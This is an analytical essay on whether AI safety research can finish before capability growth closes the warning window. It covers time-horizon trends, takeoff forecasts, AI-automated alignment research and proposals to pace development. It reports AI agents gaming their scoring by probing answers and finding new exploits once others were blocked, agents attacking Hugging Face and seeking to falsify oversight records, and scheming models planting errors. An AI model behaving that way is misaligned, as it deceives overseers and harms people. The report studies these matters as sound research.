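How much a delay matters depends on how much AI improves in the meantime. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If that pace continues for t months, the time horizon grows by a factor of

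2^(t / 3.6)

One year is 3.3 doublings, or about tenfold growth. Two years is 6.7 doublings, or about a hundredfold. Delays as long as those in the cases would have these costs at the current pace:

| Delay | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starts to withdraw the GPT-4o update | 3 days | 0.03 | 2% |
| OpenAI contains its agents after first noticing them online | 8 weeks | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
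| Anthropic replaces its first jailbreak classifiers | about a year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Sycophancy, without a remedy so far | 19 months | 5.3 | 39 times |
| Reward hacking, without a remedy so far | 21 months | 5.8 | 57 times |

The best public models can now do tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. If a team starts work on a safety problem today and needs a year to finish, models would by then be able to do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. If the team needs two years, they would be able to do tasks that take a person more than a year of full-time work. The team can test its ideas only on the models it has, so it has to hope that methods developed on today's models will also work on much stronger ones.

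METR's past figures give a similar but slightly slower rate. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and reaching 27 hours in another 20 months means doubling about every four months. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks.

The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the estimates of those task times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals only about four months of progress, so it hardly affects a comparison with research that takes years.

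The meaning of a tenfold increase is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the measure is not how long a model can work unsupervised. The tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a program, and mostly involve software, machine learning and computer security. The people who set the human times were new to each project, so they were slower than someone who knew it well.

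Other abilities are improving at different rates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Without written reasoning, models such as GPT-5.5 can answer questions that take people about three minutes, and *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the doubling time for this ability at roughly a year. After a one-year delay, models could then answer questions that take people about twice as long. This ability matters for safety because monitors that read a model's reasoning can't see what the model works out without writing it down.

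*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that work inside companies looks nothing like METR's benchmark. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real research work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. If so, what AI can do in ordinary work increases less than tenfold during a year's delay. This is only partly reassuring, because breaking into a computer system resembles METR's tasks in having a clear goal and an obvious sign of success.

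### Why five years is too far to extrapolate

Five years at the current pace would bring almost 17 doublings and multiply the time horizon by about 104,000. A model would then be able to do a single task that takes one person 1,400 years of full-time work. Nobody could time a person doing such a task, and hardly any such tasks exist. METR's definition excludes work that many people could split up and do at once.

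The rate has also changed too much for anyone to rely on it for five years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The current figure is about 110 days. The choice of rate makes a moderate difference over one year and an enormous one over five:

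| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 2 years | Growth in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 380 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 100 times | 104,000 times |

Forecasters have struggled to predict AI progress even within a single year. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the guess looked much too low. In November, with new and harder tasks, METR's highest figure was 27 hours, close to the original guess. Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of the computing budget, but there was no sign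 of a slowdown by November.

Growth could also speed up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the total time for all future doublings would be

3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … = 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

The time horizon would become infinite in three years. Since no task is infinitely long, this could mean that models had become able to do anything a person can, however long it takes. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report strong disagreement about whether to expect such a curve. They also don't know what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be.

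AI now does part of the research that improves AI, and some evidence suggests that this is speeding up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before, and attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check this well, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The speed-up may also be hard to sustain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new pace.

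### How long takeoff may last

Even a "slow" takeoff may be quick compared with these cases. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a fast takeoff as going from automated AI research to AI far beyond human abilities within months, and a slow one as taking years because AI also has to automate factories and other physical work. Many people who worry less about AI catastrophe expect no takeoff, even if AI automates science.

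Several people shortened their forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the chance that AI will be able to do all office work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the group's model by assuming that AI improves more slowly at judgements that are hard to check, which moves the forecast date from June 2027 to February 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can replace all human AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

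Few of the delays in the cases would fit into these periods. If the warning window (W) for a new problem closes in June 2027, developers would have about seven months, enough to withdraw a model or tighten controls, but not to do research on the scale of any case here. If it closes in February 2029, they would have 26 months. Partial protection against jailbreaks took about that long to develop, and longer to get into general use. RLHF needed nearly five years, which is longer than either period.

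Irreversible harm could come later or earlier than the AI capabilities being forecast. The window could stay open longer if people keep control of very capable systems for years, or if the systems never become dangerous enough to matter. It could also close earlier if a less capable model does irreversible harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

Time during takeoff may also be worth more than time before it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a reconstruction of OpenAI's reasoning by two outsiders, argues that during takeoff researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments can respond to what they see. One reader guessed that a month of alignment research during takeoff is worth ten months of it beforehand. In that case, seven months during takeoff would be worth almost six years of earlier research, more than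 RLHF needed. The history of reward hacking supports the general idea, because researchers could do little of the work until they had realistic models. But no data supports the figure of ten, and better models to study would not make organisations replace their software faster.

### Whether people will notice the problems

A long window helps only if people can see what is wrong. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued online that a gradual takeoff would expose many alignment problems early and that industry would work on them. John Wentworth replied that developers would train their systems to hide the problems, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. He argued that the danger of an AI takeover would therefore never look much more obvious than it already did.

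Shlegeris expected people to notice anyway once they used such systems every day. He wrote that most machine learning researchers already agreed, partly from using it themselves, that Facebook's news feed was optimized for clicks in a way that users disliked. He thought small AI catastrophes and the systems' growing intelligence would also make the larger danger more obvious. Watching systems become more intelligent would affect even people who had never ruled that out, because seeing something happen is often more persuasive than an argument.

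Wentworth thought this stopped one step too early. When users complain about clicks, Facebook changes what it measures, and the complaints stop. An echo chamber lasts longer because it looks fine to the person inside it, although other people can see the harm and put pressure on the company. Faults that nobody notices or connects to the news feed are the most likely to survive. Companies have a commercial reason to keep making changes only until customers see no problem, and some of those changes may create new hidden faults.

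Sycophancy fits Wentworth's account of the incentives well, since OpenAI removed the extreme flattery that users noticed and milder flattery remains. The experiments on reward hacking fit it more closely, because training made a model's casual conversations or written reasoning look better without stopping the bad behaviour.

Wentworth's prediction that the danger would never look more obvious has been much less accurate. The attack on Hugging Face was a small catastrophe of the kind Shlegeris had in mind, and it led to lawsuits and to bills in Congress. Researchers had also measured sycophancy long before most customers complained about it. Firms that respond only to complaints may miss faults that customers don't notice but independent testing would find.

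The cases can't settle the matter, because the table lists only problems that someone has noticed. Cryptographers missed the newly discovered weaknesses in encryption for decades, which shows that unnoticed problems exist.

### What the pandemic suggests

Even a visible danger may not get a sensible response. In 2020 some alignment researchers debated what the coronavirus pandemic implied for a gradual AI takeoff. One saw the response as a mass failure of institutions, since the problem was straightforward and well understood. American regulators held up testing. Hospitals did not start reusing protective equipment even when it was clear they would have to within a month. Governments imposed lockdowns three weeks after simple arithmetic had shown they were needed. Institutions that handled a familiar danger this badly might do worse with an unfamiliar one.

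Another participant agreed that institutions had probably failed, but thought a gradual takeoff would be different enough that they might not fail the same way. They might adopt terrible policies, notice, and correct them. Companies full of specialists would make many of the decisions, and if alignment turned out to be impossible, people could agree not to build powerful AI. This participant, who took the optimistic side, put the chance of human extinction in a gradual takeoff below 80% and probably below 50%.

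The doubling times support part of the optimist's case. If infections double every three and a half days, a three-week delay allows six doublings, whereas six doublings of AI's time horizon take almost 22 months. California could enforce SB 53 within a year of proposing it, and the EU banned nudification apps eleven months after the Grok scandal. So some governments can act within a few doublings of the time horizon, which was nearly impossible with the virus. But the EU's rules on general-purpose models took 63 months, or more than 17 doublings at the current pace.

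But OpenAI's handling of its agents looks a lot like the failures of early 2020. Staff knew about the agents' message board two weeks before the attack and let the test continue. Even companies full of specialists can misjudge what they see. The pessimist had also expected some AI companies to be cautious, as New Zealand and Singapore were, and others to lack the political will. A careful AI company can't protect anyone from a careless one the way New Zealand could protect its own people by closing its borders.

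Regulators authorised the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery. Earlier research on related coronaviruses and on the vaccine technology contributed to this speed. As with post-quantum cryptography, researchers did much of the slow work before the emergency began.

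## Whether AI can shorten safety research

If AI could do the slow work of safety research within weeks, people could start on a problem late and still finish in time.

AI could shorten the research lead time, L, in two ways. A developer can run many copies of a model at once, which speeds up parallel research. Each copy may also think faster than a person, which would speed up serial research. A million copies working at human speed could not finish the 25-year pieces in Soares's example any sooner, but copies that worked ten times as fast would need two and a half years.

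Copies are also much easier to add than staff. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that once an AI can do a job, an employer can assign any number of equally skilled copies to it without having to search for them.

### The steps that stay slow

Some steps will not speed up much. An experiment takes as long as the computers need, and people have to read a result before they can approve it. Suppose a research programme takes ten years, and a fifth of that time goes on such steps. If AI makes everything else k times as fast, the programme takes

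2 + 8/k years

| Speed of everything else (k) | Years to finish | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 6 | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.6 times |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.8 times |
| unlimited | 2 | 5 times |

Raising k from 10 to 100 saves less than nine months, whereas halving the slow steps at k = 10 would save a year.

The size of the slow part varies between problems. Researchers working on human feedback mostly had to wait for better language models, and AI assistants could have shortened that wait only by working on capabilities. The NIST competition took years because cryptographers needed time to attack the candidates. Much of that work is thinking, so AI might shorten it. People would then have to decide whether a month of failed attacks by AI is as reassuring as a decade of failed attacks by humans.

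Human checking may be the tightest limit. One rough calculation, based on 2023 figures for the world's AI chips, assumes a developer whose models write 20 million tokens (fragments of words) a second. Each copy writes 50 tokens a second, and ten copies together do the work of one researcher at five times human speed, which gives the developer 40,000 AI researchers. Working around the clock at that speed, each does about 15 months of human work in a month. If an expert could check one researcher-month of work in a day, a thousand experts would get through about 3% of the output. The number of tokens needed for a given amount of research is mostly a guess, but even if it were much higher, the human supervisors would be overwhelmed.

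The work may also become harder to check. AI systems doing the research might invent new programming languages and write huge programs in them. A person would have to judge whether a line of that code contains a security flaw. Other AI systems could do some of the checking, but people would need a reason to trust those systems too.

### Research that is hard to judge

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether people can safely hand alignment research over to AI. He proposes aiming for an AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product".

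Carlsmith now thinks he was asking the wrong question when he asked how hard it would be for people to align a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human abilities, without help. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research, so anyone who can build one can also build a competent AI alignment researcher, which is probably much easier. These AI researchers could then do most of the remaining work faster than people could.

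His main worry is that people won't be able to tell whether the AI's research is good. If they can, they can train the AI on their judgements and correct its mistakes. Otherwise, they may end up training it to confirm their existing opinions or to cheat on whatever test they use, as models already do in other work.

Alignment researchers' experience of judging each other's work may not be enough for judging an AI's. They usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, and they may not have that with an AI. They also still disagree about which human research in their field is worthwhile.

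How hard it is to judge safety research depends on the kind of research. Some alignment work can be scored, for example by how often jailbreaks succeed against a model. Experiments without a single score are harder to judge, but scientists have a good record of judging them because they can repeat an experiment or test a theory's predictions. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, such as working out how a system that nobody has built could go wrong, or whether an overall safety plan makes sense. People can judge such work only by thinking and arguing about it, which often fails to produce agreement in philosophy and politics.

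Finding the right concepts is also the part of alignment that Soares expects to be serial, meaning that its steps have to be done one after another. If both views are right, the work that most needs a faster researcher is also the hardest to hand over to AI.

Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first. AI systems could run huge numbers of experiments on better ways to check AI's work, including interpretability and having models debate each other in front of a human judge. People could then use those methods on the conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that the first step needs no major conceptual advance.

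Some people think that experiments can't provide the deep understanding that superintelligence would require. Carlsmith replies that much deep understanding can be tested. Relativity, for example, was a conceptual advance, but it made predictions that physicists could check. This is a good answer if theories of alignment make similar predictions about systems that are safe to test, but it doesn't help with a theory that can only be decisively tested on a system powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

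Checking is harder still if the AI is scheming, meaning that it is secretly trying to gain power. It could hold back its best ideas or plant errors where people are least likely to look. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and hoped that the first AIs capable of doing research would not be either. The behavior of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 does not refute him, because they were mostly trying to fool scoring software, but they also looked for ways to falsify the records that people would have used to check on them.

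### What AI researchers have done so far

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of three experiments at Anthropic. AI agents had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

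Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, probably several times as long as the two people did, but they finished sooner, and L depends on elapsed time.

The result did not carry over well to a real product. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a much stronger Claude model, using Anthropic's production systems, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they changed single answers and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct ones. When the team blocked some tricks, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is becoming the design of tests that agents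 can't exploit, rather than coming up with ideas and trying them out.

The second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking, which developers have not solved. Teams of five agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. Depending on the failure, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

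Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a fair contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea.

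A third test was closer to ordinary development. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Developers have worked on sycophancy and reward hacking for more than a year and a half without fully fixing either, so this much progress in days is impressive. But higher benchmark scores do not yet show that the problems are fixed. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that teaches models to cheat. Some failures are also too rare or too new to have benchmarks. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of the agents' records, but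 it relied on the agents' habit of writing down such plans.

In all three tests, the agents also had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues chose such tasks partly because they are safer to automate, since a benchmark can show whether a method works without a person having to judge it. The tests are good evidence about the alignment research that is easiest to check, but weak evidence about the conceptual research that worries Carlsmith.

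Broader measures suggest that AI is taking over more of the research but has not yet made it much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do next. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, its choices at difficult points in real research matched human judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

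Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not believe in August that AI had made its research twice as fast, although Claude wrote a large majority of its code. The parts of research that AI did not speed up could explain this. If AI made coding ten times as fast and changed nothing else, research would be at least twice as fast only if coding had previously taken up about 56% or more of the time.

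### Postponing questions for AI to answer

If AI will soon do research cheaply, some of today's work may be wasted. *Which questions can't we punt?* (Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar, 2026) makes this argument about AI strategy, the study of how people should handle the arrival of advanced AI. The researchers expect AI to eventually increase the capacity for such work 100-fold, perhaps in about five years. Extra work today could then be worth orders of magnitude less, unless people need the answer before that point or the work helps AI to assist sooner.

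They therefore recommend concentrating on decisions that people will have to make in the next few years. They would assume by default that later problems, including the alignment of superintelligence, can wait unless there is a particular reason to work on them now, such as that a question may need a lot of serial time. They also recommend a low-effort first attempt at most questions, in case they are wrong about what can wait.

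Cotton-Barratt made a similar argument in 2015, that a year of work matters less if many people will work on the problem later. Here the later workers are copies of an AI, so there could be far more of them.

Toby Ord, who wrote about the case for waiting in 2014, replied that the conclusion depends on how certain the later help is. Suppose there is a probability p that AI will do 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and otherwise no extra help comes. If the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the total work, then compared with a case where no help is coming, an hour today is worth

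(1 − p) + p/100

This is about a half at p = 50% and about a tenth at p = 90%. A factor of two is often too small to justify changing topics, since a person's best project in one area can easily be more than twice as valuable as their best project in another. The same assumptions imply that, among equally important questions, one with a 50% chance of later help should get half as much total effort as one with no chance, and one with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much.

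Ord also doubted that anyone could often be more than 90% sure of getting such help. The people who need it may not have access to the best AI, or they may need the answer early to have time to persuade others. AI could also become very good at engineering well before it is good at philosophy.

Cotton-Barratt agreed with the calculation but questioned how to use it. He argued that work done now matters mainly if the help fails to arrive, and he was unsure how much influence people would have in that case. He suggested that making sure the help arrives might be more useful. He also thought a probability above 90% was reasonable for some questions. For example, people living before the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the moon.

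Another reader pointed out that strategy consists almost entirely of thinking, while other preparations have delays that thinking can't remove. People have to build systems to detect and defend against new diseases, coalitions take time to form, and organisations need years to install encryption standards that cryptographers have already finished. Early work can also make later AI more useful. Just as employers find it easier to hire for a job they know how to do, researchers who have worked on a problem may find it easier to recognise a good answer from an AI.

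For alignment, the timing condition is a stricter test than the calculation. Postponing a problem is safe only if, when AI help arrives, enough of the warning window is left for the steps that AI can't speed up plus the adoption time. In the ten-year example, those steps alone take two years.

### The same labour speeds up capabilities

Developers can use the same agents to make AI more capable, which shortens the warning window, W. If AI makes capabilities research c times as fast and safety research s times as fast, and people take as long as before to respond to a problem and adopt the remedy, then

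slack = W/c − (R + L/s + A)

The first example in this report had a window of six years, five years of research and a year each for response and adoption. AI would change it as follows:

| Capabilities research | Safety research | W | R + L + A | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | No faster | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| No faster | 5 times as fast | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Twice as fast | Twice as fast | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
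| Twice as fast | 5 times as fast | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Doubling the speed of both safety and capabilities research makes the outcome worse, because the window halves while response and adoption still take two years. If capabilities research becomes three times as fast, those two years take up the whole window, leaving no time for safety research.

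AI may well speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because more capabilities work has a clear score. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that cheating and flattery by AI also hinder capabilities research, which gives companies a commercial reason to make AI's work easier to check. But he thinks those efforts could come too late, or could leave conceptual alignment research behind. In a June 2026 report on AI that improves itself without human help, Anthropic described whether alignment can be solved in that situation as "something we are least certain about", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

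The balance also depends on what developers tell their agents to do. A company that is a few months ahead of its rivals could stop improving its models and assign every copy to safety research. In the calculation with 40,000 AI researchers, each month of that lead would allow about 15 months of serial thinking. Experiments and human checking would still take as long as they do now. The company would lose its lead at once if somebody stole the model.

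## Slowing capabilities to give research time

Pacing, or deliberately slowing capabilities, would lengthen the warning window, W, rather than shorten the time research takes. Each year of delay adds a year to W, and therefore to slack, as long as safety research continues.

### The proposals of 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The following week, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested four ways for the United States to do this at home:

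- **A pause.** Companies stop improving their best models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares.** Companies use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves about 5% for capabilities.
- **Older models.** Companies may use a model for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government sets a maximum, such as 1% a month.

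Under the minimum shares, companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research. An inspector would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, but a company has little reason to pass off capabilities work as safety research if its competitors can read the results.

The group considers a risk limit the best option if the government can implement it well. A fixed share of computing power slows progress mostly at the start of takeoff, whereas extra time is more useful towards the end, when the danger is greater and AI is better at helping. But a risk limit depends on the judgement of assessors, and companies would press them for low estimates.

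In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the next month, Anthropic's chief executive also argued for slowing down (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had progressed much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading AI company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with other governments, including authoritarian ones.

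Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, outlined principles for a law, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version itself. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compared this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

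"Pacing" can therefore mean almost anything from a two-week delay to a full stop. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that nobody knew what the term meant or how pacing would work, so opponents could attack measures its supporters did not want. The AI Futures Project has since estimated how much time some of the measures would gain. The figures for waiting periods and training come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and those in the last row come from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

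| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One large training run starts six weeks late, while other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two milestones |
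| At most 15% of computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | about a year until AI's self-improvement takes off |

These estimates come from a forecasting model and are very uncertain, but the differences between them are large. A company can announce a six-week delay and lose only a few days of progress, because its researchers keep finding better methods during that time.

### A year or two, or many years

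Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, so he believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The history of reward hacking supports the claim that today's models are more informative.

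The AI Futures Project does not believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States can't slow down for that long by itself without losing its lead, so the group wants an international agreement. It would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

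The two sides agree that one year would help. In an example from August, the AI Futures Project supposed that a full-speed takeoff had a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that good regulation within the United States could cut this to about 40%. That is still far above the "very small" risk that Amodei considers achievable. Amodei supports international coordination too, but Lifland reads the November essay as implying that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough.

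The cases give some idea of how much time a new remedy might need. Suppose serious work on a problem starts with either 7 or 26 months left in the warning window, roughly the time between early December 2026 and the two forecast dates used earlier. The delay needed just to finish the research, before anyone adopts the result, would be:

| If the research takes as long as | Months | Delay needed with 7 months left | Delay needed with 26 months left |
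|---|---|---|---|
| Partial protection against jailbreaks | about 24 | 17 months | none |
| Getting models to follow instructions | 57 | 50 months | 31 months |
| New public-key encryption | 92 | 85 months | 66 months |

One or two extra years would be enough only for the first row. But if AI made research three times as fast, the 57 months would shrink to 19, and a one-year delay would be enough even with 7 months left. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will speed up the hard parts of alignment research. People who expect little help from AI should want a delay of many years.

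### Competition with China

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not slow down too. Anthropic has argued that democracies rather than authoritarian governments must lead in AI. Amodei gives this as one reason for rejecting a pause, and calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

How much time the United States could spare depends partly on why China is behind. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods and would have less to copy.

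Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important lead is in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The company could then match its rival's pace with part of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. It could also use the time to prevent theft, since a spy who copied the model could erase most of the lead overnight. Racing also causes delays. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

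This is a good argument for a modest slowdown. It is a weaker argument that an American company could recover after falling behind, because the figure of 1.9 assumes that both companies have equally capable AI to help with their research. It also depends on export controls continuing to limit China's supply of chips. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz criticises much of the essay but agrees with this.

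None of these replies covers a delay of many years, so the AI Futures Project turns to an agreement between governments. This could give researchers years or even decades, but both governments would have to accept it and be able to check on each other. If the deal collapsed, the world could be worse off, because countries would have built up large amounts of computing power that they were not using for capabilities, and could use it all at once in a very fast takeoff.

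### The cost of waiting for AI's benefits

If advanced AI could cure most diseases, delaying it would mean more deaths. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes this seriously. Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

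Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. But this compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances, waiting is often better if the initial risk is high, and the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is shorter when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, and also when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, the model recommends never launching.

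Bostrom counts only people who are alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept longer delays, because extinction would prevent all of those future lives. Even counting only people alive today, a delay of a year or two is easy to justify if it makes AI much safer. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would save more lives than are lost by waiting if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.8 percentage points. In the AI Futures Project's example, the reduction is 35 points, though that is in the chance of an AI takeover, which some people might survive.

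### Gan's model of a limit and a deadline

All these arguments depend on how much a month of research improves safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a government that doesn't yet know this but promises both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a limit and that no AI milestone will arrive more than a year late.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months, so with a year's delay the laboratory has 30. At any moment

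monthly risk = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) / 2ⁿ

where n is the number of times safety research has halved the danger. The limit is 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together, or about a 5% chance of catastrophe in a month.

Without any safety research, merely running the final model would carry a risk of 2.82 a month. At that rate, catastrophe within a month would be about 94% likely. This is 57 times the limit, so the research has to halve the danger

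log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8 times

Under Gan's assumptions, a laboratory that uses all its computing power for safety research needs 2.9 months per halving. The whole job then takes about 17 months, well within the 30 available. If the research is only *a* times as productive as assumed, the job takes 17.2/*a* months, and both promises are possible only if

17.2 / *a* ≤ 30, so *a* ≥ 0.57

At half the assumed productivity, the research would take more than 34 months, and no schedule could keep both promises.

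A productivity of 0.57 may still not be enough, because the calculation includes no computing power for building the stronger AI and leaves out the danger of advancing to it. Gan therefore constructs a policy that covers both safety research and building the stronger AI. For the first year, the laboratory does only safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, so by the end of the year it has four times as much. Repeating the original 18-month path then takes an eighth of its computing power instead of the half it would have taken at the start. The other seven-eighths go to safety research, and every milestone arrives exactly a year later than on the original path.

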